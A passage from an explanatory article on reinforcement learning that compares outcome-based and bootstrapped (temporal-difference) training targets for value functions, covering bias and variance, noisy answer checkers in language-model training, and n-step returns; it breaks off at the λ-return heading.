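# Training targets for value functions: observed outcomes and bootstrapped estimates

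## What the value of a state is and why it is never observed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from a numerical score of how things went, rather than from examples of correct decisions. Many such systems contain a value function, now usually a neural network, which estimates, as a number, how well things will turn out from the current situation. Chess and Go programs use value functions to compare positions they have no time to play out to the end, and some methods of training language models use them to judge unfinished answers.

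A value function learns from examples that pair a situation with the number the function should output. A person can label a photograph for image recognition, but nobody can label a chess position in the middle of a game with its value, because that value is an average over all the ways the game might continue, and only one of them happens. Every training method therefore uses a stand-in for the value: the final result of the game, the system's own estimate for a later position, or a blend of the two. The choice affects how fast the function learns and which errors remain in it.

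### States, policies and returns

A *state* is the situation in which the learner makes a prediction, such as a board position with one side to move, the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm, or a question together with the part of the answer written so far. Theory usually assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future (the Markov property). The accuracy of some methods depends on this assumption. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be random, as when a program plays one move 70% of the time and another move 30% of the time.

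After each action the learner receives a *reward*, which is a single number and is often zero. One run from a starting state to an end, such as one game, is an *episode*. The *return* from a state is the total reward that the learner actually collects from that state to the end of the episode. In many problems later rewards count for less, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

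return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect with a corridor of three squares and a goal just past the last one. Entering the goal pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9 the best possible return is 1 from the square beside the goal, 0.9 from the square behind it and 0.81 from the farthest. With γ = 0 only the square beside the goal is worth anything at all. With γ = 1 all three squares are worth 1, and the numbers no longer give any reason to prefer the short route to a long one. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem, and a different γ means different right answers. Board games and question answering mostly do without discounting and pay a single reward at the end. The return is then just the *outcome* of the episode, 1 for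 a win or a correct answer and 0 for a loss or a wrong one.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, which is the average return over every way the episode could go, weighted by probability. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) equivalently defines it as the mean return over all trajectories that begin at the state, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and rewards in one run.

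The definition of a state's value includes the policy because the policy sets the probabilities of the trajectories that follow. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), only three trajectories can follow from a certain state. Two policies give these trajectories different probabilities, and that difference alone makes the state's value 0.5 under one policy and 7.5 under the other. "The value of this state" is therefore incomplete unless a policy is named. The *optimal value* is the value under the best possible policy.

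These numbers can differ widely, and none of them need equal the reward. Take a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, in which any action on one special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the learner to the opposite edge, four squares away. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. If the learner moves at random, the special square has a value of about 8.8, which is less than the reward of 10 because the learner will probably bump into the edge in the next few moves. If the learner always walks straight back, it receives the 10 again on every fifth step, and the square's value is 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

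### Four things called ground truth

In discussions of value functions, "ground truth" can mean the reward received, the outcome of one episode, the value under the current policy, or the value under perfect play. All four can differ in a single chess endgame.

Computers have completely solved the ending of king, rook and bishop against king and rook, and most positions that arise in real games are draws if neither side makes a mistake. But the defence is hard to play, and the side with the bishop often wins in practice. The grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it in all 27 of his attempts. Suppose a program of middling strength plays one of the drawn positions against itself many times, and the side with the bishop wins 40% of the games and draws the rest. A draw counts as 0.5. In the current game, the side with the bishop goes on to win.

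| Quantity | In this position | Can the learner observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the next move | 0 | Yes, at once |
| Outcome of this game | 1 | Yes, when the game ends |
| Value under the current policy | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 | No, though the average of many games approaches it |
| Value under perfect play | 0.5 | Only where someone has solved the game exactly |

It may look odd that perfect play gives the lower number. In a problem with a single decision-maker the optimal value can never fall below the value under some other policy. In a two-player game perfect play improves the defender as well, and here the defender has more to gain from it. (Against one fixed, fallible defender the best policy for the attacker would score at least 0.7.)

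An evaluation of 0.7 for this position is accurate for the program's own games but wrong for perfect play. "Value" can legitimately refer to either, and confusing the two causes many misunderstandings. The same difference arises when a model writes text. A half-written solution with a slip in its second line may have an optimal value of 1, since a perfect writer would notice the slip and correct it. If the model writing the solution reaches the right answer from there only one time in ten, the value under its current policy is 0.1. Below, "value" means the value under the current policy unless otherwise stated.

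### One episode is one draw

The return from a state is random, and the state's value is the mean return. One trajectory shows only one possible outcome. In the chess ending, the value is 0.7, but the learner observes a return of either 1 or 0.5. The exception is a problem with no randomness in the policy or the world, where every episode from a given state unfolds the same way and its return is the value.

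Averaging helps when states recur. In blackjack, the player has a decision to make in only 200 distinct situations, so a simulator can play one policy repeatedly and average the results for each situation separately. When the policy is to draw cards until reaching 20 or 21, the averages approximate every value very well after 500,000 games. After 10,000 games, they are still irregular for hands with an ace that can count as 11, because those hands are rarer.

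Go has far too many states to estimate each one's value by averaging its outcomes. *From model-based to model-free* (Wu, 2024) puts the number of possible boards at about 10¹⁷², compared with at most 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. A program meets nearly all of its middle-game positions only once, so it has a single outcome for each. Learning is still possible because a neural network treats similar positions similarly, and so in effect averages over their outcomes. How well this works depends on whether the positions it treats as similar have similar values. A simulator that can restart from a chosen state can instead generate many outcomes for that state, but each one requires simulating a whole episode.

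The policy usually changes during training, and the value of a state changes with it. Last month's games were played under last month's policy, so averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of the state's value under that policy, when the value needed is the one under the current policy.

### The update rule

Nearly all the methods in this field adjust their predictions in the same way:

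new prediction = old prediction + step size × (target − old prediction)

The *target* is the number that training moves the prediction towards, and the *step size*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. Murphy writes learning from complete returns and learning from later predictions as two cases of this formula with different targets. With a neural network, the update changes weights instead of a table entry, so it also shifts the predictions for other states, but the target is used in the same way.

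The rule averages the numbers it is given. Wu runs it on 5, 2, 9, 10, 1 and 3, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The prediction becomes 5, then 3.5, 5.33, 6.5, 5.4 and 5, which is the mean of the six numbers. Other schedules of shrinking steps also lead to the mean in the long run, provided the steps don't shrink so fast that the prediction stops changing too early, or so slowly that the noise never averages out.

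In practice step sizes often stay constant, and noise in the target then makes the prediction fluctuate. Consider a position from which the program wins 60% of its games and loses the rest. If the prediction is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, a win moves the prediction to 0.55 and a loss moves it to 0.45. The average change is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 upward, so each game moves the prediction five times as far as the average change. Even after thousands of games the prediction keeps fluctuating around 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. For independent targets, the long-run variance of the prediction is the variance of the target times α/(2 − α), where α is the step size. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.035 but makes learning roughly ten times slower.

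Now suppose the targets have a mean other than 0.6. The rule will move the prediction to that mean in the same way, because it averages out the scatter in its targets but cannot correct their mean.

### Bias, variance and the 60% position

These two defects have standard names. Here Y is the target, v is the true value, and m is the average of Y over all the ways it could have come out.

- The *bias* of the target is m − v, the gap between its average and the true value. More data of the same kind does not remove it.
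- The *variance* is the average of (Y − m)², the squared scatter of the target around its own mean. In plain speech this is noise.

The usual overall measure of error is the *mean squared error*, the average of (Y − v)². To see how it splits, write Y − v as (Y − m) + (m − v) and square the sum. The squared terms average to the variance and to the squared bias. The cross term is 2(m − v)(Y − m), and it averages to zero because Y − m does. Hence

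mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias of an estimate depends on the quantity being estimated. In the rook-and-bishop ending, the outcomes of the program's games average 0.7, so they are unbiased estimates of the value under the program's own policy. They have a bias of 0.2 as estimates of the value under perfect play, and more games between the same players would not reduce it.

Back to the position that the program wins 60% of the time, with a win scored 1 and a loss 0. The value is 0.6. A single outcome has no bias, since outcomes average 0.6 by definition. It misses by 0.4 when the program wins and by 0.6 when it loses, so its variance is

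0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Suppose the learner also has an estimate of 0.55, perhaps from an earlier stage of training. As long as this estimate stays fixed, it is off by 0.05 in the same direction every time, but it has no variance. Its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 1/96 of the expected squared error of the single outcome.

Averaging several outcomes reduces the error. The average of n independent outcomes is still unbiased, and its variance is 0.24/n. This equals the fixed estimate's squared error of 0.0025 when n = 96 games. Even then, the two errors are equal only on average, and roughly three in ten batches of 96 games will give an average further from 0.6 than 0.55 is. To be 95% confident that the average is within 0.05 of the true value, whatever the position, one would need 738 games by Wu's general bound.

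The figure of 96 is inversely proportional to the square of the estimate's bias. If the estimate were off by 0.1, the average would match its accuracy after 24 games, and if it were off by 0.01, after 2,400. The figure also depends on the position. Where the program wins 95% of the time, the variance of an outcome is only 0.0475, so 19 games are enough to match an estimate that is off by 0.05. Beyond the break-even point, the average stays more accurate than the estimate. With 960 games in the original example, the average has a mean squared error of 0.00025, while the fixed estimate's error remains 0.0025 however many games the program plays.

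The error of a single target does not settle which kind of target to train on. It also matters how much averaging the learner will do afterwards and where the errors in the estimate come from. In the 60% position, almost any estimate has a smaller expected squared error than a single outcome, whose variance is 0.24. Even a constant target of 0.5 for every position has a squared error of only 0.01 there, twenty-four times smaller. Yet a network trained on that constant would learn nothing, because it contains no information about which positions are better than others. The outcomes do contain that information, and although they are very noisy, training over many games can recover it.

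According to Wu, targets range from complete returns, which have no bias but large variance, to targets based on the learner's own predictions, which have large bias but small variance. The practical question is when an imperfect estimate makes a better target than an observed return.

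## Final outcomes as training targets

The most direct target for a state is the return that the learner collected from that state onward. This is called the *Monte Carlo target* because it relies on random sampling. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, every position gets the same target, 1 or 0, depending on who won.

A single outcome is a poor measure of a position's value, as the 60% example showed. It can still be a good training target, because minimizing squared error over many noisy outcomes moves the prediction toward their average.

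### Why fitting to noisy outcomes gives the value

Suppose the learner predicts a number c for a state with value v, and the return from that state is G. The expansion that split the mean squared error into bias and variance also gives

average of (G − c)² = variance of G + (v − c)²

The variance of G does not depend on c, so the left side is smallest when c = v. In the 60% position, the average squared error is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.24 for 0.6, and 0.25 for 0.7.

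A neural network's training loss averages this expression over many states, with common states counting for more. The noise adds a constant, and the rest of the loss is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the true values. The same predictions therefore minimize the loss whether the network is trained on outcomes or on the true values.

This depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, is also smallest at the mean. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 1 in the 60% position, so a learner that minimised absolute error would treat every position it usually wins as a certain win.

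### First-visit and every-visit averaging

In some problems an episode can pass through the same state several times. Wu distinguishes *first-visit* Monte Carlo, which uses only the return from the first time the state occurs in an episode, from *every-visit* Monte Carlo, which uses the return from each occurrence.

Suppose a game has a single state, and each turn gives a reward of 1, after which the game ends with probability 1/2. The value of the state is 2, the average number of turns. In an episode of k turns, the return is k from the first visit, k − 1 from the second, and so on down to 1. First-visit averaging uses only the return of k, which has a mean of 2, so its estimate is unbiased. Every-visit averaging over one episode gives (k + 1)/2, which has a mean of 1.5, so its estimate is biased downward.

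After one episode, every-visit averaging is still more accurate than first-visit averaging, with a mean squared error of 0.75 against 2, because its estimates vary less. Its bias disappears as the average includes more episodes, and first-visit averaging then becomes more accurate. After a large number n of episodes, the mean squared error is about 3/n for every-visit and 2/n for first-visit. The two methods give the same result when the states are partly written answers, because an answer only gets longer and so never returns to an earlier state.

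### How the variance of a return builds up

The noise in a return comes from individual steps. After each step, compare the reward plus the discounted value of the new state with the value of the old state. The difference, δ, is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. With true values it averages zero from any state. Adding up the discounted differences over an episode cancels all the intermediate values and leaves G − v, the gap between the return and the value of the starting state. Since each δ averages zero whatever happened before it, the differences are uncorrelated and their variances add:

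variance of G = average of (δ₀² + γ²δ₁² + γ⁴δ₂² + …)

*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a more general version, which divides the episode into segments of any fixed length and covers averages of several returns.

Long episodes make returns noisy when rewards accumulate. If each step adds an independent reward with variance 1, an undiscounted return over 100 steps has variance 100. Discounting limits this growth, so even in an endless episode the variance is only about 5.3 with γ = 0.9 and about 50 with γ = 0.99.

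The variance of a single win-or-loss result, by contrast, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so it never exceeds 0.25 however long the game lasts. A longer game only spreads the same variance over more moves. Suppose the next move from the 60% position leads equally often to a position worth 0.8 and one worth 0.4. That move accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.24, and the rest of the game for the other 0.20. Most of the noise in an early position's target thus comes from much later events, including unrelated blunders.

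### The case for training on outcomes

A common argument runs: outcomes are ground truth, so train on outcomes. Spelled out, it says that a least-squares fit converges to the mean of its targets in each state, that the mean outcome from a state is the state's value, and that the fit therefore converges to the value. The reasoning is valid, but it needs five premises:

1. The policy whose value is wanted played the episode from that state on.
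2. The episode ran to its end.
3. The result was recorded correctly.
4. There are enough independent episodes.
5. The learner can represent the conditional mean, that is, a separate mean outcome for each state.

Targets have the wrong mean if the episodes were played by a policy other than the one being evaluated, stopped early, or were recorded incorrectly, and collecting more of the same data does not correct this. More data helps when there are too few independent episodes. If the learner cannot represent the mean, its design has to change.

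#### Which policy played

Only the moves after a position affect its value, so it does not matter who played the earlier ones. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used this fact to train AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in October 2015 became the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, they describe using two policies, one that imitated human experts and a stronger one that had improved by playing against versions of itself. To create a training example, they let the imitating policy play up to a random point, made one random legal move, and let the stronger policy finish the game for both sides. From each game, they kept only the position just after the random move.

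The early moves varied the positions, and the outcomes were still unbiased samples of the stronger policy's value. A random move after the recorded position would have biased the outcomes, as exploratory moves do in ordinary self-play.

Silver and colleagues wanted the value under perfect play, and used the value under their strongest policy as the closest approximation they could sample. In AlphaGo, a value function trained on that policy's games worked better than one trained on the imitating policy's games.

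#### Episodes that stop early

Some tasks have no natural end, and some episodes take too long to finish. If the learner counts only the first H rewards and no reward exceeds r_max in size, the bias is at most γᴴ r_max / (1 − γ) by Wu's bound. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this limit is about 37 for H = 100 and 0.66 for H = 500. Without discounting, there is no such guarantee.

The same problem arises when a language model's answer reaches a length limit. For example, a model might answer a question correctly in 60% of attempts if it could always finish, but the limit cuts off 20% of the attempts, half of which would have been correct. Scoring the unfinished answers 0 gives an average of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Leaving them out gives 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, because the finished attempts are correct more often than the unfinished ones would have been. But if the model will always work under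 this limit, running out of room counts as a failure, so the value is 0.5, and the state should include how much room remains.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, reports that penalising cut-off answers adds noise to the reward. Leaving such answers out of training helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long.

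#### Many positions with one result

AlphaGo is also the best-known example of training on too few independent outcomes. Silver and colleagues first trained its value network on complete games between strong amateurs on an internet server. The full collection held 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so an average of about 184 positions shared each game's result.

Successive positions differ by a single stone, so a network that recognises the game can reproduce the result for all of its positions at once. This lowers the training error without teaching the network what makes a position good. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games the network had not seen. (AlphaGo scored wins as +1 and losses as −1, so these figures are not comparable with the errors for outcomes of 1 and 0.)

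The team then generated 30 million positions by the method described above, each from a separate game. The error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The small gap between the two is evidence that memorising had nearly stopped. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the second test used the program's own games, which may be easier to predict than human ones. The new data also contained almost 190 times as many games, so discarding neighbouring positions was not the only cause of the improvement. Keeping one position from each human game would have left only 160,000 examples.

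This solution took a lot of computation because each training example required an entire game. But the resulting network is good evidence that training on single outcomes can teach a network their mean. On positions from human expert games, one evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out 100 times with the stronger policy and averaging the results, and it used 15,000 times less computation. The same difficulty arises in language-model training when every part of a generated answer shares one label.

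#### What the learner can represent

Fitting a value function to final outcomes gives the mean outcome for each state only if the learner can assign each state its own value. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two kinds of position, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.3, and the better kind occurs three times as often. Its best single prediction is 0.75, which is too low for one kind and too high for the other, and more data will not change this. Checking the overall average would not reveal the problem, because the prediction is correct on average across both kinds.

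A more flexible network could tell the two kinds apart, but it could also memorise more outcomes, as AlphaGo's first value network did. The number of independent outcomes therefore limits how flexible a network can safely be.

### Results recorded wrongly

In chess or Go, a program applies the rules and records the result without error. When a language model answers a mathematics question, the outcome usually comes from an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a reference answer, and this comparison is sometimes wrong.

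Let p be the true success rate from a state. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Out of all attempts, a fraction p(1 − b) are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted. The average recorded outcome is the sum:

observed mean = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

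Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation for a single answer. As p goes from 0 to 1, the observed mean changes linearly from a to 1 − b, with slope 1 − a − b.

#### When the ranking survives

If a and b are the same for every state and a + b is below 1, the slope is positive, so a better state still has a higher observed mean, but the differences between states shrink. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, true values of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.52 and 0.45, and it takes about twice as many episodes to tell them apart. If a + b equals 1, all states have the same observed mean, and if it is above 1, the ranking reverses.

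Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers swapped right and wrong for 40% of the training questions, so that a and b were both 0.4 overall and the slope was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% after training with correct records. With half the questions swapped, it learned nothing. The formula did not predict the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed with 30% swapped, even though a slope of 0.4 should only slow learning. The experiment trained policies, and a policy that learns by comparing answers with one another needs only their ranking. A value function that is supposed to output a probability would learn the wrong values from swapped records even if it ranked the answers correctly.

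Averaging more records does not remove the bias, because the average converges to a + p(1 − a − b) rather than p. For the 60% position with a = 0 and b = 0.14, it converges to 0.516, a bias of −0.084. After about 35 episodes, this bias contributes as much to the mean squared error as the remaining noise does, and with more episodes it accounts for most of the error.

#### How often checkers are wrong

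The figure of 0.14 comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who found that rule-based checkers for mathematics rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They tested three checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators. At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. The checkers accepted 78% to 95% of correct answers on mathematics, depending on the dataset and the checker, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

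*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This figure is easy to mistake for b, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. If all the answers it accepted were correct, b would be 28% if it had accepted half of all answers and 9% if it had accepted 80%.

The table applies the formula to three measured pairs of error rates. The language-model judge in the second row accepts a third of wrong answers, so when the model succeeds from a state one time in ten, it appears to succeed almost four times in ten.

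| Checker | a | b | Slope | Observed mean if p = 0.1 | Observed mean if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Language model as judge, mathematics (Gupta and Joshi) | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Strictest rules, general science (Huang and colleagues) | about 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

#### Errors that differ between states

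The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are the same everywhere, and in practice they vary. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A half-finished solution to a hard problem might have a true value of 0.6, and one to an easy problem a true value of 0.4. Even if this checker never accepted a wrong answer, the observed means would be 0.31 and 0.40, which reverses the ranking.

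Some errors are systematic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checker configurations on rewrites of correct answers that were equivalent by construction. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle, and many of the failures came from trivial changes such as an added full stop. These acceptance rates are not estimates of b, because models do not produce such rewrites at the same rates. One checker also tolerated a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. If a model gets a question in the 10,000-or-more range right half the time and is off by one another 30% of the time, its recorded success rate will average 80% however many times it tries.

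If a and b are known, the learner can undo the error on average by replacing each record R with (R − a)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. The corrected records have the right mean, but their variance is 1/(1 − a − b)² times as large. This factor is about 2 here and 25 when a + b = 0.8.

This correction can still help when its assumption of constant rates fails. Cai and colleagues also tested such a case, accepting wrong answers 20% of the time and rejecting correct ones 5% or 45% of the time, depending on the format. A small model averaged 20.3% across six mathematics tests before training, 17.6% after training on the raw records, and 31.2% after training with the correction.

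Cai and colleagues estimated b during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Measuring the error rates once at the start would not be enough, because they change as the model improves. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught by the checker without a reference answer fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. At 17%, a is 0.83, so any false-negative rate above 0.17 would reverse the ranking.

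## Later predictions as training targets

The result of a game depends on both the quality of an early position and everything that happened afterwards, and it is known only when the game ends. The learner can train much sooner on its own prediction for the next state, which takes one more move into account. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by moving each prediction towards the next reward plus the prediction for the next state.

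The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a drive home. On leaving the office, a driver predicts that the journey will take 30 minutes. It is raining when she reaches her car, so she raises the prediction to 40. She lowers it to 35 when she leaves the highway, where traffic was light, then raises it to 40 when she gets stuck behind a slow truck. On turning into her own street she predicts 43, which is correct. A Monte Carlo learner waits until she is home and then moves every prediction towards 43. A TD learner moves the 30 towards 40 as soon as she reaches the car, and the 40 towards 35 when she leaves the highway. The successive changes of +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 add up to 13, the total error of the first prediction. Monte Carlo learning corrects the first prediction in proportion to this total, whereas TD learning corrects it in proportion to the first change,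 +10.

### From the Bellman equation to the TD rule

The return from a state s is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state s′. Averaging over everything that can happen gives the *Bellman equation*:

v(s) = average of [r₁ + γv(s′)]

This step relies on the Markov property, because the average return from s′ must not depend on how the learner got there.

A learner cannot use the equation directly. It does not know the true values on the right-hand side, and it usually does not know the probabilities needed for the average either. TD learning puts the current prediction V(s′) in place of v(s′), and a single observed step in place of the average. With the resulting target, the usual update rule becomes

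new V(s) = V(s) + α[r₁ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the step size. The quantity in square brackets is the *TD error*, δ. The end of an episode has a value of zero by definition, so the target for the last state is simply the final reward. In a game that is the result, 1 or 0.

Both substitutions affect the quality of the target. In the 60% position, the next move leads equally often to positions worth 0.8 and 0.4. If the predictions for those two positions are correct, the TD target has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the final result. If both predictions are 0.1 too high, the target has a bias of 0.1 and its mean squared error rises to 0.05, which is still about a fifth of the error of a single result. But averaging over many targets does not remove the bias, which lasts until the two predictions improve. In general, the bias of the TD target is γ times the average error of the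 predictions for the next state.

### From a checkers program to a general method

Arthur Samuel of IBM used the idea in a checkers program he described in 1959. The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre. During a game, it compared the score of an earlier position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead from the current position. It then adjusted the weights to bring the earlier score closer to the later one. Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than the average person.

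Nothing in this procedure tied the scores to winning. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, points out that Samuel never adjusted the score of the last position to match the result of the game. A function that gave every position the same score would have satisfied the procedure perfectly, since successive scores would never differ. Samuel knew this, and he included a term for piece advantage that learning could not alter. This made useless scores less likely, but the other terms could still have cancelled out the piece-advantage term.

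During long runs of self-play, the program sometimes got worse. Samuel found that he could get it to improve again by setting its largest weight to zero, and he thought this moved it out of a local optimum. Sutton suggests instead that the weights had drifted towards producing scores that changed little from move to move and had little to do with who won.

In Sutton's version, the last prediction of each episode moves towards the actual result. He separated the method from game-playing and used it to predict any outcome that becomes clearer over time, such as whether it will rain on Saturday. This made the method simple enough to analyse, and he gave the first proof that a TD method converges to the correct predictions.

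### Whether a guess can learn from a guess

One objection to TD learning is that all the predictions are arbitrary at the start of training, so moving one towards another seems to add no information.

This is true of most states at first, but the last state before the end has an observed reward as its target. Once its prediction is right, the state before it has a good target too. This happens in the corridor of three squares, where the true values with γ = 0.9 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Suppose the learner starts with a guess of 5 for every square, which is far too high, and always walks towards the goal. In each sweep it replaces all three predictions with their TD targets, computed from the predictions of the previous sweep.

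| | Beside the goal | Middle square | Farthest square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After sweep 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| After sweep 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.05 |
| After sweep 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

After three sweeps, the initial guess no longer affects the values. The first sweep updated the middle square toward an uninformative estimate, but the resulting error was temporary because that estimate was soon corrected.

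A later prediction can be a better target than the actual outcome. Sutton imagines a game position that a player knows from long experience loses 90% of the time. The player reaches a new position, which leads to this bad one, but wins anyway. Monte Carlo learning uses the win as the target and so raises the new position's value, while TD learning uses the bad position's estimated chance of winning, 0.1. If the new position always leads to the bad one, 0.1 is the correct value and the player won by luck.

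The example assumes that the player has judged the bad position correctly and that the position is equally bad however it is reached. Sutton gives a case where the second assumption fails. The bad position usually loses, but it always wins when it follows the new position. The Markov property does not hold here, and TD learning would undervalue a winning position, while the observed results would show its real value.

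### Convergence with a table of values

The corridor has no randomness, and its end is only three steps away. A more general argument shows that a learner that stores a separate prediction for each state in a table also reaches correct predictions in problems with randomness, loops or no end.

Suppose first that the learner can compute the average target for every state. Let e be the largest error of any current prediction. The average target for s is the average of r₁ + γV(s′), and the true value is the average of r₁ + γv(s′). Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards:

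error of the average target = γ × average of [V(s′) − v(s′)]

An average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so the new error is at most γe. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less, which makes the update a *contraction*. With γ = 0.9, the largest error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 sweeps and below a hundredth after 44. The same subtraction shows that the Bellman equation has only one solution, because the largest gap between any two solutions would be at most γ times itself, and so zero.

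Board games usually have no discounting (γ = 1), so the discount factor does not shrink the error. The error instead goes away because games end. After k sweeps, the error for a position is at most the largest initial error times the probability that a game from that position is still going after k moves. This bound goes to zero if every game eventually ends. The argument requires the values of finished games to be fixed at their actual results, because otherwise any constant value function would satisfy an undiscounted Bellman equation with no rewards.

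A real learner sees one sampled step at a time rather than the average. Sutton proved that under TD learning, the expected prediction for every state still converges to the true value from any starting guess, provided that the problem has a finite number of states, every episode ends, the step size is small enough, and the learner updates after each episode. The predictions themselves keep fluctuating around the true value, as they do with any noisy target and a constant step size.

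Later proofs showed that the predictions themselves settle on the true values under these conditions:

- The policy stays fixed.
- The learner keeps returning to every state.
- The rewards have finite variance.
- The step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, which here means that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that updates with exact averages reduce the error geometrically, as in the argument above, while sampled updates have only slower, sublinear guarantees. Rawat also notes that there are no global guarantees when the values are not stored in a table. With a neural network, the predictions diverge in some settings.

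### Two games on a short chain

An example with two states is enough to show how the two methods differ. Every game starts in A, moves to B and then ends in a win (1) or a loss (0). The predictions for both states start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the learner updates A before B. It wins the first of two games and loses the second.

| | TD: A | TD: B | Monte Carlo: A | Monte Carlo: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
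| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the win | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After the loss | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

In the first game, the TD target for A is B's prediction of 0.5, so A does not change. The win raises B to 0.55. In the second game, A's target is 0.55, which raises it to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.505. The loss then lowers B to 0.495. Monte Carlo learning moves both predictions towards 1 after the win and towards 0 after the loss, so they stay equal.

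With TD learning, A's prediction went up during the game that the learner lost. The win has raised A's prediction by a tenth as much as it raised B's, while the loss has changed only B's prediction so far. The loss will start to affect A in the third game, which will move A's prediction to 0.504 however the game ends. With Monte Carlo learning, A's prediction already reflects both results, and it is slightly below 0.5 because a constant step size gives more weight to the latest game.

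However, Monte Carlo learning does not use the connection between A and B. If the learner then played a hundred games that started in B, its Monte Carlo prediction for A would stay at 0.495, but its TD prediction would move towards the improved estimate for B the next time a game passed through A. When every game visits both states, this connection gives TD learning no extra information, and the only visible effect of using it is the delay.

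Part of the delay comes from the order of the updates. If the learner updates B before A, A's prediction is 0.505 after the win and 0.504 after the loss, so each result affects A's prediction in the game that produced it. Sutton expected this backward order to give the best predictions when learning from stored data. However, the learner must wait for the end of the episode, which TD learning otherwise avoids.

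### n-step returns

A learner does not have to choose between one step and the whole episode. It can collect rewards for n steps and then use its prediction for the state it has reached. This target is the *n-step return*:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where sₙ is the state after n steps. If the episode ends before that, G⁽ⁿ⁾ is the complete return. One-step TD learning is the case n = 1, and Monte Carlo learning is the case where n is at least the length of the episode. On the A, B chain, n = 2 already gives the Monte Carlo target for A.

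The contraction argument also applies to n-step targets. Subtracting the true value from the average n-step return cancels all n rewards and leaves γⁿ times the average error of the prediction for sₙ. The largest bias of the n-step target is therefore at most γⁿ times the largest error of the current predictions. The lecture notes *Lecture 8* call this the error reduction property. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.9 for one step, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

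This guarantee is much weaker in an undiscounted game, because γⁿ is 1 for every n. A ten-step target from the opening of a chess game depends just as heavily on a prediction as a one-step target does. The prediction may be more accurate because it concerns a later position, but the formula doesn't ensure this. The longer target replaces predictions with actual results only near the end, where many games finish within ten moves.

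### The λ-return

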